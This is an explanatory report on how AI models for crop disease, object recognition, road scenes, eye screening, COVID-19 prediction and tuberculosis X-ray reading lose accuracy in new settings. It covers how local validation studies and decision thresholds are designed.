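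Newer designs help somewhat. Benabbas, Brahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Plant Disease Diagnosis*, tested potato models on 945 photographs from a farmers' app, Africa, Peru and the internet. Transformers, which relate distant parts of a picture to each other, did better than conventional image networks. A general model of images and text, not specially trained on plants, also looked promising. The training and test photographs differed in their share of healthy leaves (7% and 28%) as well as in their backgrounds, so p(y) had changed too.

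Field photographs in the training set make a larger difference. *AgriPath* (Mooraj, Pantazopoulos and Suglia, 2026) uses about 111,000 laboratory and field pictures of 16 crops. Its measure is F1, which combines sensitivity and PPV, averaged across all crop and disease pairs; a perfect score is 100. Conventional networks trained only on laboratory pictures scored about 97 on other laboratory pictures and between 4 and 6 on field pictures. Part of this drop is artificial, because the networks could not learn pairs that had no laboratory pictures. The same networks trained on both kinds of picture scored 70 to 75 on field pictures, and the best model that handles both images and text scored 78.

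Models trained on some of PlantDoc's own pictures now get about two thirds right. *A100* (2026) reports that its plant-image model scores 99.96% on PlantVillage but 65% on PlantDoc and 77% on PlantWild, another set of outdoor photographs. Sapkota, Roumeliotis and colleagues raised accuracy on PlantDoc from 63.9% to 68.5% by adding a general model of images and text (*Fusing Perceptual Vision Experts with Multimodal LLMs for Explainable Plant Disease Diagnosis*, 2026).

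A high score on field photographs can mislead in the same way as one on PlantVillage if the training and test pictures come from the same source. The best systems that Sapkota and colleagues tested were right more than 98% of the time on pictures that a robot took in Cornell University's fields, but they were trained on pictures from the same campaigns. *Robust Plant Disease Diagnosis with Few Target-Domain Samples* (2025) cites a study of more than 220,000 field photographs in which F1 was 98 to 99.5 when the training and test pictures came from the same field.

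Accuracy can fall even when a model is moved between datasets from the same country. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers* (Paul, 2026) tested models on three Bangladeshi collections of rice leaf pictures, one taken in a studio and two in the field. Models trained and tested on the same collection had an average F1 of 90 for the studio pictures and 62 and 64 for the two sets of field pictures. Models trained on one collection and tested on another had an average F1 of 44. Random guessing would have done about as well, because these tests offered only two or three possible answers.

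Removing the background raised the average score by about 7 points, which could be due to chance, so backgrounds are probably only part of the problem. Paul also tried a common automatic adjustment that resets some of a model's internal averages to suit the new pictures. It lowered the average score for two of the three networks. The harm tended to be greater where the mix of diseases differed more between collections, which suggests that adjusting for new inputs can do harm when that mix has changed too.

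The PlantVillage project later moved on to field photographs. Nuru, a free phone app that grew out of the Tanzanian cassava work, was trained on 2,756 leaf photographs taken at field sites in coastal Tanzania. Taking experts' diagnoses as correct, Mrisho and colleagues found that Nuru was right 65% of the time, against 40–58% for agricultural extension officers and 18–31% for farmers. The people tested had 15 seconds to judge each projected photograph, so they may do better with a plant in front of them. When Nuru checked six leaves on each plant in the field, its diagnoses matched the experts' 74–88% of the time. An imperfect app may therefore still be more accurate than the advice most farmers can get.

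### Household objects

DeVries and colleagues found a gap in object recognition between richer and poorer homes in Dollar Street, which shows that recognition can fail even when no laboratory pictures are involved. Their test was lenient, since a service needed only one right answer among its five best guesses. All the annotators who judged the answers lived in the United States, though the researchers thought this made little difference.

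The researchers blamed both the concentration of training pictures in a few countries and the use of English words to search the web for them. When they searched the photo site Flickr for the same nouns in English and Hindi, the results looked clearly different. Differences between homes also change p(x), as when a toothbrush is in a house without a bathroom. In other cases, the relationship between how an object looks and what it is called changes. *Culture Affordance Atlas* gives the example of a straw mat that Dollar Street lists as a bed.

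Newer models have not clearly closed the gap, although the tests also have flaws. *SigLIP 2* reports a slightly smaller income gap, but its models still reach only 50–55% accuracy on Dollar Street without special training. They get more than 90% on GeoDE, the other worldwide collection. *STAMP* found larger gains in richer homes, but its sample left out the poorest homes, covering only monthly incomes from $210 to $1,841.

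The widening gap between Europe and Africa that Richards and colleagues reported may be partly due to how labels were matched. To test models trained on ImageNet, they had to match Dollar Street's labels to ImageNet's, and "roof" became "tile roof". A model that correctly recognised a thatched roof would be marked wrong. Better models might be marked wrong in this way more often, so the measured gap could grow even as the models got better at recognising objects.

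Recording how photographs differ is one way to find out why a model performs worse on some of them. For *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), annotators compared about 14,000 Dollar Street photographs with typical pictures of the same object. They noted differences in pose, size and style, and whether something blocked the view.

### Roads in India

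Driving data combine several of these changes, although the evidence is more descriptive. *IDD* (2018), which introduced the India Driving Dataset, tested a model that did well on Cityscapes, a standard collection of European street scenes. The areas it labelled there overlapped with the correct ones by 70% on average. On Indian roads, mud often hid the road's edges, and the model often labelled flat ground beside the road as road, even where it might not be safe to drive. Auto-rickshaws, advertisements attached to vehicles and the light at dawn and dusk also caused difficulty.

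The dataset contains 10,000 images from 182 drives, according to *Evaluating Computer Vision Techniques for Urban Mobility on Large-Scale, Unconstrained Roads* (2021). Seven years after the dataset's release, *Solving Scene Understanding for Autonomous Navigation in Unstructured Environments* (2025) reported that methods that worked on Cityscapes still tended to do poorly on it. *RoadscapesQA* (2026) added more than 9,000 images, partly because existing Indian collections had too few rural and night-time scenes.

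## Testing accuracy on local data before deployment

Malawi's health ministry can learn from the developer's answers which gaps in the data to worry about, but not how much those gaps will reduce accuracy. To find that out, the ministry needs local validation, which means measuring a finished model's accuracy on data from the place where people will use it. This is necessary even if a regulator has approved the product. In *ESR Essentials*, European imaging specialists advise their own hospitals to test products locally even if they carry the CE mark, which the EU requires for sale. WHO found that the accuracy of tuberculosis software varied substantially between settings, even with the same product at the same threshold.

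*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) compared commercial systems for detecting diabetic eye disease at two sites in north India. One product, which the US Food and Drug Administration had approved, dropped out after interim results showed low specificity. The other three read 1,099 photographs of 500 eyes. An ophthalmologist found disease in 27% of the readable eyes. One system flagged 89% of all the eyes, which gave it a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 14%. The project chose another system, with a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 96%, although a comparison of sensitivity alone would have favoured the first.

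### Setting up the test

The ministry should write down the software's version number, image settings and threshold before the first patient arrives. The Stop TB Partnership, an international alliance against tuberculosis, warns that versions of the same product can perform differently, including in subgroups such as people with HIV. In north India, the company spent four months changing the winning product before a health centre started using it, so the 68% and 96% figures strictly describe an earlier version. The project measured accuracy again, but the new sensitivity and specificity for detecting any disease look swapped. The paper gives a sensitivity of 99.6%, which is impossible if the software flagged 124 eyes and graders found disease in 189.

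*Hidden Signals in Serum Protein Electrophoresis*, a paper on laboratory AI, recommends enrolling consecutive patients and running the software in the background, so that nobody acts on its output during the test. If a company wants to adapt its model to local images before the test, the paper recommends using separate data and reporting accuracy before and after the adaptation.

The staff who will take images after deployment should also take the test images, using the same machines. In Malawi that means clinic staff with portable X-ray machines. Duggal and colleagues gave their optometrists 15 days of training and set up dark rooms, where patients sat for at least two minutes so that their pupils would widen. A clinic without such training or a dark room may get less accurate results.

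The team also needs a reference standard, the method for determining who has the disease. For tuberculosis this should be a laboratory test of a patient's sample. For eye disease it is usually grading by people, who should work independently of each other and without seeing the software's answers. A senior grader should settle disagreements, and the team should publish how often they occurred. If only routine medical reports exist, the team can fall back on calculating how far plausible errors in the reports could have shifted the results, as *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan* describes.

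Accuracy tests need to include images that graders cannot read. At the Indian health centre, graders could not read the images of 50 of the 686 eyes, and 21 of those 50 eyes had cataracts. The software still gave a reading for 46 of the 50. Excluding the unreadable eyes first, as many studies do, would have hidden this failure.

Giving the reference test only to people the software flags saves money, but it hides the cases the software misses. Suppose the ministry screens 5,000 people, of whom 150 have tuberculosis, and the software flags 600, including 120 of the 150. If only those 600 get a laboratory test, the ministry will learn that PPV is 20%, but it will find none of the 30 missed cases and may conclude that sensitivity is 100% when it is actually 80%. Vanobberghen, Keter and Jacobs (2024) note in *Computer-aided detection thresholds for digital chest radiography interpretation in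 tuberculosis diagnostic algorithms* that incomplete testing also makes it hard to choose a threshold.

Testing a random sample of the people the software classifies as negative solves this in principle. WHO's *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, written for tuberculosis programmes, includes the option of having a human reread all the abnormal X-rays and 10% of the normal ones. That is a sensible routine check, but 10% is too few to measure sensitivity well when the disease is rare. In the example, a tenth of the 4,400 negatives would contain about three of the 30 missed cases on average, but could easily contain none or six by chance. The ministry's estimate of sensitivity would then be 100% or 67%. Testing a larger share of the negatives would help, particularly those who scored just below the threshold, as long as the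 analysis corrects for oversampling them.

### How many people to test

Sensitivity depends only on people who have the disease, so the number of true cases determines the size of the study. The usual formula is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here n is the number of true cases, p is the expected sensitivity and d is the acceptable margin of error. The 1.96 corresponds to a 95% confidence interval. To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points, the team needs 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.0025, or about 139 true cases. If 3% of the people screened have the disease, the team needs to test about 4,600 people. The roughly 4,500 without the disease are enough to estimate specificity to within about one percentage point.

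| Expected sensitivity | True cases needed | People to test at 3% prevalence | People to test at 20% prevalence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 139 | 4,633 | 695 |
| 80% | 246 | 8,200 | 1,230 |
| 70% | 323 | 10,767 | 1,615 |

If a team chooses its sample size using the developer's sensitivity of 90% but then finds 70%, its margin of error will be nearly 8 percentage points instead of 5. Duggal and colleagues planned more cautiously, for a sensitivity of 70%, and also allowed for ungradable images and people who declined to take part. With 133 diseased eyes, their sensitivity estimate of 68% for the best system still had a confidence interval of 60% to 76%.

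The team needs an even larger sample if it recruits people in clusters, such as villages. People in one village are often alike, and the same worker may photograph them all, so each extra person adds less information. Statisticians multiply the sample size by a "design effect", 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of cases per cluster and ρ measures how similar results are within a cluster. With seven cases per village and a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 1.3. The team would then need 181 cases, or about 6,000 people in 26 villages instead of 4,600 in 20. A person's two eyes are also a cluster, though many eye studies treat them as independent.

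Measuring accuracy in subgroups can be the most expensive part of testing. To estimate sensitivity among people with HIV to within 5 percentage points, the ministry needs 139 cases from that group.

A cheaper design compares patients who already have a diagnosis with people who don't have the disease. A chest hospital might supply 139 such patients in weeks. They are likely to be sicker than people found by screening, which makes sensitivity look better than it will be after deployment. *Systematic scoping review of external validation studies of AI pathology models* recommends following such studies with one that enrols patients as they arrive.

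### House-to-house eye screening in India

Few published tests come as close to everyday screening in a poorer setting as *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* (Nunez do Rio, Nderitu and colleagues, 2022). Field workers with little training went door to door in cities and villages across 20 regions of India and photographed the eyes of people with known diabetes or high blood sugar. They used a handheld camera and did not dilate pupils, because restrictive policies make dilation uncommon outside clinics. The analysis covered 20,489 eyes of 11,199 people.

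The Singapore Eye Research Institute developed the software on photographs of dilated pupils. The optics company Zeiss sold it for use with this camera on undilated pupils, so the field workers were using it much as Zeiss intended.

Human graders found referable disease, meaning disease serious enough to need a specialist, in 3.8% of the eyes and judged 16.0% ungradable. The software's sensitivity for referable disease was 62.7%, meaning it found about 484 of the 772 affected eyes. Its positive predictive value was 29.6%, as it also wrongly flagged about 1,150 other eyes.

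The 62.7% sensitivity somewhat understates how well the software worked for patients. The software could also label an eye "ungradable", and people with ungradable eyes also go to hospital. If it labelled a diseased eye ungradable, the study counted a miss, although the patient would still have seen a specialist. Sensitivity for all eyes that needed a hospital visit, whether diseased or ungradable, was 72.1%, with a specificity of 85.7%.

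The software's most common dangerous mistake was to give a clean result on a photograph that the graders could not read. The published percentages show that it cleared about 1,130 eyes that needed a hospital visit, and at least 840 of these had unreadable photographs. It would also have sent about a quarter of all the eyes to hospital, nearly half of them unnecessarily.

Sensitivity in clinics is usually near 90%. Nunez do Rio and colleagues cite an earlier study of Google's software at two Indian clinics, where sensitivity was 88.9% and 92.1%. Those photographs were also taken without dilating eye drops, so the lack of drops probably can't explain the whole difference. The comparison is rough, though, because the software was different.

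Results varied widely among the 20 sites. The share of ungradable eyes ranged from 1.5% to 38.8%, and sensitivity for referable disease from 26% to 100%. The site with 100% sensitivity had only 12 diseased eyes, so its result is weak evidence. The 26% figure is more reliable because it comes from 92 diseased eyes, at least 52 of which the software classified as not needing referral. Only 8% of the eyes at that site were ungradable, half the overall rate. The researchers attribute most of the problems to image quality, but the software can evidently miss disease even when the share of ungradable images is low.

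The software may be able to do better than this. The graders saw every photograph of an eye, usually including one centred on the optic nerve, but the software saw only those centred on the macula, the middle of the retina, as its instructions required. Nunez do Rio and colleagues therefore call their results a worst case.

The graders agreed only moderately with each other on referable disease, with a kappa of 0.60 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Against the final grades, the software's kappa was 0.47, compared with 0.66 for the graders at the local sites. This comparison favours the graders because their answers helped determine the final grades.

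The same group, Nunez do Rio, Nderitu and colleagues (2023), later trained a new model on the field workers' photographs. *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images* reports a sensitivity of 93.9% and a specificity of 96.0%, about as good as one human grader measured against another. Local training data explains only part of the improvement, because the new model also used two photographs of each eye, and the researchers left out eyes without a usable pair. They also added patients from eye clinics, 89% of whose eyes had referable disease. The AUC was 0.985 for everyone together but about 0.95 within each group, so part of the higher figure probably comes from telling clinic patients apart from people seen at home. An AUC of 0.95 on photographs taken mostly in people's homes is still good, and it suggests the camera was not the main obstacle,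 at least for readable images.

### British COVID-19 models in Vietnam

The COVID-19 models that Yang and colleagues took from Oxford to Vietnam use tables of numbers rather than images, which creates different problems. The first was that hospitals in the two countries recorded different things. Only 14 measurements were available in both, including heart rate, temperature, white cell count and sodium. Earlier versions with more blood tests had reached an AUC of 0.86 to 0.89 in Britain, but versions limited to the 14 shared measurements reached only 0.76 to 0.82 there. A local team can check for this problem in advance by comparing the model's inputs with what its clinics record.

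The Vietnamese records also contained some implausible values. One patient's haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, was recorded as 11 grams per litre, perhaps because somebody entered a value in grams per decilitre, which would make the figure ten times too low. The researchers left such values in because they wanted to test the model on real data. A hospital should check its own data for them before using a model.

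Measurements with the same name may also mean slightly different things in different hospitals. Yang, Clifton and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating machine learning bias between high income and low–middle income countries*, found that breathing rate and temperature differed most between the British hospitals and the one in Ho Chi Minh City. They suggest that busy staff there didn't always count breaths carefully unless a patient looked unwell, and note that the hospital took temperatures under the arm with non-digital thermometers. When they removed temperature from a neural network trained on both countries' data, its AUC in Ho Chi Minh City rose from 0.72 to 0.77. When they removed breathing rate instead, it fell to 0.69, so an unreliable measurement can still be useful.

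The original study trained its models on 115,658 hospital visits in Oxford, 701 of them by people with COVID-19. It then tested the models on 72,223 patients in Britain and 3,431 intensive care patients in Vietnam.

The researchers tried two remedies. One was fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new data instead of starting again. They used the earliest 20% of a Vietnamese hospital's patients for this, another 20% to set the threshold, and the later 60% for testing, roughly as a hospital would have to do in practice. The other remedy was to train a new model on those same early patients alone. These are the AUCs for the neural networks:

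| How the model was trained | Tested in Ho Chi Minh City | Tested in Hanoi |
|---|---:|---:|
| Oxford data only | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Oxford data, then fine-tuned in Ho Chi Minh City | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Oxford data, then fine-tuned in Hanoi | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Ho Chi Minh City data only | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Hanoi data only | 0.61 | 0.66 |

Fine-tuning on about 360 patients in Ho Chi Minh City recovered roughly half of the gap to the British results. It helped just as much in Hanoi, although that version used no data from there. Perhaps the model was learning about intensive-care patients with infections rather than about one hospital. The researchers did not test a Vietnamese model on British patients, so their results can't show whether the loss would be as large in the other direction.

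The adapted model was still not very useful. Its specificity in Ho Chi Minh City was about 40%, so it flagged about six in ten patients who did not have COVID-19.

Training on both countries' data from the start gave a better AUC in Ho Chi Minh City, between 0.72 and 0.84 depending on the method. Those models had more blood measurements and about three times as many local patients to learn from. But their specificity there was only 16% to 24%, probably because the researchers chose one threshold for everybody, using a group of patients that was only about 1% Vietnamese.

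### Where models transferred well

Google's eye-screening software has done much better in India than the software in the house-to-house study. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked a random sample of 4,537 of the more than 600,000 patients the software had screened in the southern state of Tamil Nadu. For severe disease, its sensitivity was 97.0% and its specificity 96.4%. It rated the few severe cases it missed as moderate, so those patients still got a referral.

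Some of this success comes from how the researchers, several of whom work for Google, measured it. They counted accuracy only on readable photographs on which three ophthalmologists had reached a consensus, which leaves out the most doubtful cases. Severe disease is also easier to see than moderate disease. The software classed 20.9% of the photographs as ungradable, compared with 13.1% for the ophthalmologists. The programme also referred the patients whose photographs the software couldn't grade, avoiding some mistakes on poor images by sending more people to specialists.

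But the programme also differed from the house-to-house study in ways that help patients. It used fixed cameras at 45 clinics and hospitals. Staff took up to three pictures of each eye, and if none was readable they dilated the pupils and tried again. Google had also included data from Indian hospitals in the training set.

The Singaporean model that worked in Zambia had no African training data, so local training data can't be essential. Bellemo, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence using deep learning*, tested it on 1,574 people with diabetes who came to a mobile screening unit. They counted ungradable images as needing referral, so their results are fairly comparable with the Indian figures for all eyes that needed a hospital visit. Sensitivity was 92.3% in Zambia and 72.1% in the Indian homes, and specificity was 89.0% and 85.7% respectively. Researchers in Singapore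 developed both systems. The gap seems more likely to come from how people took the photographs than from the patients' nationality. A review of eye-screening AI in LMICs, *Effectiveness of AI-Based Tools in Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy*, similarly concludes that models can adapt well to new populations if clinics standardise their workflow and photography. It also notes that most of the studies were small, short and limited to particular sites.

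How well a model works in a new country may also depend on what it predicts. In *Lost in Translation*, Bachina, Garin and colleagues trained models on American chest X-rays to predict patients' sex, age and race, then tested them on seven datasets from Brazil, India, Vietnam, China, Japan and Spain. The models for sex and age worked well on most of them. The predictions of race were far from what national censuses would suggest, although a census is a crude check on who visits a particular hospital. Sex and age leave similar physical signs everywhere, whereas racial categories depend partly on the country that defines them. A model that predicts a diagnosis could work well or badly abroad, depending on whether doctors in different places apply that diagnosis to the same signs.

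Training on local data can bring only a small advantage in ordinary chest X-ray reading. *Classifying abnormalities in chest radiographs from Vietnam using deep learning* reports an F1 of 66.8 out of 100 for a model trained on Vietnamese images. An earlier system trained on images from elsewhere scored 65.3 on Vietnamese data, and a gap that small could easily come from the choice of test images.

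Programmes that can't afford a full study sometimes rely on evidence from a neighbouring country. According to *Implementing an artificial intelligence system into a diabetic eye screening programme*, a team in Kilimanjaro, Tanzania, chose a Singaporean product partly because it had published results from Zambia, worked offline and was approved in several countries. That is a reasonable way to decide which product to test first, but the Zambian patients came from five urban centres in 2012, and the Indian sites got very different results from one another with the same camera and software. Before relying on the Zambian figures, a programme like Kilimanjaro's would need to check at least its own share of ungradable images and a sample of the eyes the software passes.

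## Setting the decision threshold for a local programme

Even if the software passes its local test in Malawi, the ministry must still decide which patients to send for further tests. Software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis gives each X-ray a score, from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 1, rather than a diagnosis. A higher score means that the lungs look more like those of someone with the disease, but a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% chance of having it. People who score above the threshold the ministry chooses cough up sputum, and a laboratory checks it for the bacterium, usually with a rapid genetic test called Xpert.

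Stop TB Partnership's *Introduction to Threshold Selection*, a training course, illustrates the choice with 15 people, three of whom have tuberculosis:

| Threshold | People tested | Cases found | Cases missed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 75 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 50 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 35 | 7 | 3 | 0 |

At the lowest threshold, four people without tuberculosis take a test. Each test costs money and takes laboratory time, so the best threshold depends on both how many tests a programme can do and how well the software reads X-rays.

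Since 2021, WHO has recommended such software as an alternative to human readers for people aged 15 and over, but it has not set a standard threshold. It asks programmes to calibrate the software by choosing a threshold with data from the people they will screen. The severity of the disease can affect the scores, as can other lung diseases and HIV, so one country may need separate calibrations for a city hospital, a miners' clinic and a rural district. After calibration, WHO advises programmes to keep comparing the software with human readers and laboratory results.

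### How a programme in Manila chose its threshold

Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*, describe a quicker way to calibrate. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières was screening people from an X-ray truck in Tondo, a poor and very crowded district of Manila, in the Philippines. It used version 7 of CAD4TB, a Dutch product that scores X-rays from 0 to 100. The team set the threshold in five steps:

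1. Before the software arrived, radiologists had referred 224 of 641 people for a sputum test, or 35%.
2. The team ran the same 641 X-rays through the software and ranked the scores. The 224th highest was 27.03, so a threshold of about 27 would refer the same number of people.
3. The laboratory could take 30 of these referrals a day, and the truck screened up to 87 people a day. On the busiest days, the software could therefore refer at most about 35%. Sending more would have delayed results, and many people in Tondo move away quickly.
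4. The team started at 25, slightly below 27, to miss fewer cases. In the first two weeks the software referred 33 of 88 people, or 37.5%. A threshold of 28 would have referred 29 of them, so the team raised it to 28.
5. After nearly eight months, the team compared test results by score. Only 1.5% of tests were positive for people who scored 28 to 31, against 3.5% for scores of 32 to 35. The team raised the threshold to 32.

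The evidence for the early steps is weak. Matching the radiologists' referral rate doesn't mean referring the same people, and the team chose that starting point partly so that staff would accept the software. The change to a threshold of 28 depended on four people out of 88. With so few people, a true referral rate below 35% could easily have produced 37.5% by chance. But the team was monitoring the results and could change the threshold again, so a mistake at this stage would have done limited harm.

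There were far more data behind the move to 32. By then the software was referring 32.6% of people, which the laboratory could handle, so the team was choosing to save tests rather than being forced to. The paper's counts show how many extra tests it takes to find one more case as the threshold falls:

| Threshold lowered from | Extra tests | Extra cases found | Tests per extra case |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
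| 60 to 50 | 215 | 39 | 6 |
| 50 to 40 | 401 | 23 | 17 |
| 40 to 32 | 561 | 19 | 30 |
| 32 to 28 | 402 | 7 | 57 |

Raising the threshold from 28 to 32 would have saved 402 tests and missed 7 of the 340 known cases. WHO's 2021 planning figure for an Xpert test is $13, so finding each of those seven people cost about $750 in tests. Another programme with the same figures could reasonably decide to pay that. Staff in Manila at first resisted a change that would find fewer cases, but accepted it after seeing how few people with the lowest scores tested positive.

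The manufacturer's recommended threshold of 60 would have saved 1,579 tests and missed 88 of the 340 cases, or 25.9%. The paper's discussion gives the share missed as 15.5%, but in its table that figure applies only to the 39 additional cases missed when the threshold rises from 50 to 60.

After the team moved the threshold to 32, the share of screened people with a positive test fell from 4.9% to 4.2%. Losing 7 cases in 340 would account for only about 0.1 points of that 0.7-point fall. The rest could be chance, or the truck may have visited neighbourhoods with less tuberculosis.

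### Cases below the threshold

All 340 people known to have tuberculosis had scored at least 28. While the threshold was 28, about 5,400 of the 7,994 people screened scored lower. The programme also took sputum from people with symptoms such as a long cough, whatever their score, but it did not test most of the others. If one in 200 of those 5,400 had tuberculosis, that would be another 27 cases. Asking about symptoms would probably have missed some of them, since 26% of the people with tuberculosis in the country's 2016 national survey had no symptoms.

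Carnimeo and colleagues give sensitivities of 96% at a threshold of 28 and 97% at 32, but these describe only people who scored above the threshold. The two figures also can't both be right for the same group, because raising the threshold can't increase sensitivity. Nobody knows what share of Tondo's tuberculosis cases the programme found.

A much larger study in Uganda shows how much assumptions about untested people can change the estimated sensitivity. Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, screened 52,835 people with qXR, an Indian product that scores from 0 to 1. For most of the study, they asked for sputum from anyone who scored at least 0.1, far below the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5. The 83% of people who scored under 0.1 did not have to give a sample. The estimated sensitivity at 0.5 was 79.1% if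 0.1% of those people had tuberculosis, but 65.6% if 0.3% did, which is the estimated national rate.

The same problem affected the Lesotho survey that Vanobberghen and colleagues analysed. According to a review by Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), *Beyond overall accuracy*, the estimated share of people with tuberculosis ranged from 0.83% to 2.72%, depending on how the missing test results were filled in. *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis*, from rural South Africa, therefore recommends testing everyone's sputum in a pilot before choosing a threshold.

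Sputum tests miss cases too. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest X-ray Computer-Aided Detection Software* followed 483 South Africans who lived with someone who had drug-resistant tuberculosis. A single routine sample identified only 7 of the 23 people who already had the disease. More than 30% of those with a high X-ray score but a negative routine test were found to have tuberculosis, either after more thorough sampling or during follow-up. Some apparent false alarms in Manila may therefore have been real cases, and a programme that raises its threshold because few tests are positive could miss more cases than it expects.

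### Why a threshold can't be borrowed

Different products can give the same X-ray very different scores. Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues ran 12 products on X-rays from 774 people in South Africa's national survey, 258 of whom had tuberculosis (*Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*, 2024). At a score of 0.5, which some manufacturers recommend, sensitivity ranged from below 50% to 89.1%.

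Some products that did badly at a threshold of 0.5 were reading the X-rays reasonably well. ChestEye, a Lithuanian product, found fewer than half of the cases at 0.5 because its scores ran low. At 0.08 it found 89.1% of them with a specificity of 61.3%, close to the better products. XrayAME, from Belgium, also found fewer than half at 0.5. Lowering its threshold to 0.02 gave a sensitivity of 88.4%, but a specificity of only 36.9%. A buyer who compared the two at 0.5 would not have learned that ChestEye needed a different threshold and XrayAME was a weaker product.

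Even the same version of a product may need different thresholds in different places. CAD4TB version 7 needed a threshold of 3 to find about 90% of the South African cases. An earlier evaluation of that version had put the threshold at 50, which would have found only 64.0% of those cases. One likely reason for the difference is that 57% of the South Africans with tuberculosis had no symptoms, and their X-rays may have looked less abnormal.

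These figures don't describe everyone in South Africa, because the survey took sputum only from people who had symptoms or an abnormal X-ray. Sung and colleagues argue that this makes specificity look too low, and they are probably right. Healthy people with clear lungs are the easiest for the software to classify correctly, so leaving them out makes false alarms look more common than they would be in a whole community. Qin and colleagues disagree, and think the selection makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high.

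A single threshold can nevertheless do well across several countries. Crowder, Thangakunam and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Tuberculosis Screening Tests in a Prospective Multinational Cohort*, tested CAD4TB version 7 on 1,392 adults who had been coughing for at least two weeks and came to primary health centres in the Philippines, Vietnam, South Africa, Uganda and India. At a threshold of 28.61, sensitivity was 90% and specificity 70.3%, which met WHO's minimum targets of 90% and 70%.

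This is good evidence that the software can distinguish cases from non-cases in varied clinics, but weaker evidence that a threshold of 28.61 will work elsewhere. The researchers chose that threshold because it gave the best result on these same patients. Accuracy also varied between countries. When the researchers combined the software with a blood test, again using the same thresholds for every country, sensitivity was 100% in India but 62.1% in the Philippines. There were only 29 Philippine cases, but even the top of the confidence interval, 79.3%, was well below 90%. *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes* found that neither version 6 nor version 7 met WHO's targets in South Africa and Lesotho, though its data were not typical of screening.

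### People with past tuberculosis or HIV

Old tuberculosis can leave scars that look like active disease. At a threshold of 0.5, qXR had a specificity of 87.3% for South Africans who had never had tuberculosis and 37.3% for those who had. It would therefore refer more than six in ten people who had recovered from the disease. *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis* also found that most of the products it tested did significantly worse for people with a history of the disease.

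A separate threshold for people with past tuberculosis would help very little. At a threshold of 0.34, qXR reached 90% sensitivity in this group, but its specificity was only 33.0%. The scores of people with old scars and people with new disease overlap too much for any threshold to separate them. An earlier X-ray of the same person, if the clinic has one, might help more because a doctor could see what has changed.

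For people with HIV, the greater danger is a missed case. Chen, Pan and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which sensitivity was 13.4 percentage points lower for people with HIV with both CAD4TB version 6 and qXR version 2. The third product, Lunit, showed no clear difference. In a Zambian study they also cite, sensitivity was 82% in people with HIV and 90% in those without, and specificity was also lower in people with HIV. The South African comparison found no significant difference for newer versions. The newer versions may be a real improvement, but only 65 of the cases in that comparison were people known to have HIV, too few to rule out a moderate gap.

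Malawi's ministry would be wise to plan for the worse result. WHO already recommends sputum and urine tests for people with HIV who have symptoms of tuberculosis or are seriously ill. A low X-ray score should not delay or replace those tests, whatever threshold the ministry chooses.

### Separate thresholds for men and women

Sung and colleagues tried setting thresholds by age and sex. In their Ugandan data, men were about four times as likely as women to have a positive sputum test. Older people had abnormal X-rays far more often than younger people but were no more likely to have tuberculosis. A score of 0.6 therefore meant a higher risk for a young man than for an older woman.

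The researchers looked for the score in each age and sex group at which about 2% of sputum tests would be positive. The thresholds were 0.47 for men under 40, 0.53 for older men, 0.52 for women under 40 and 0.89 for older women. Sensitivity was 76.9% with these four thresholds, compared with 75.0% with a single threshold of 0.65 that had the same specificity.

The gain of 1.9 percentage points was only just statistically significant. When the researchers repeated the comparison at 1% positivity, the gain was 1.6 points and could have been due to chance. A programme that already records age and sex could find the extra cases with almost no extra work. But Crowder and colleagues think different thresholds for different groups are probably impractical, because they complicate validation and everyday use.

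The four thresholds also affect whose cases are missed. An older Ugandan woman who scored 0.8 would get a sputum test under the single threshold but not under the threshold for her group. In the five-country cohort, the combination of software and blood test already found a smaller share of cases among women (81.4%) than among men (94.2%). Thresholds chosen to find the most cases overall can widen this gap. To find the same share in both sexes, a programme would have to lower the threshold for women and use more tests for each case it found.

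### When the software changes

A software update can shift all of a product's scores. Codlin, Vo and colleagues ran versions of a South Korean product on X-rays from community screening in Ho Chi Minh City (*Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, 2025). Chen, Pan and colleagues report that the median score rose from 0.35 to 0.61 after an update. At the old threshold, specificity fell from 45.8% to 23.1%, so 769 of every 1,000 people without tuberculosis would have been sent for a test, instead of 542. A new threshold restored sensitivity to 90%, but specificity was then not significantly better than with the old version.

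An update can also lower scores, so that the same threshold misses more cases, even when the new version is better. Qin, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays*, found that newer versions of CAD4TB and qXR clearly outperformed the older ones. But in preliminary figures from the Stop TB Partnership, a threshold of 60 gave a sensitivity of 92% with CAD4TB version 6 and 88% with version 7. A programme that updated the software and kept that threshold would have missed 12 in every 100 cases instead of 8. Fehr, Gunda and colleagues (2023), in *CAD4TB software updates*, also found that different versions needed different thresholds, and called for caution from users and regulation by the authorities.

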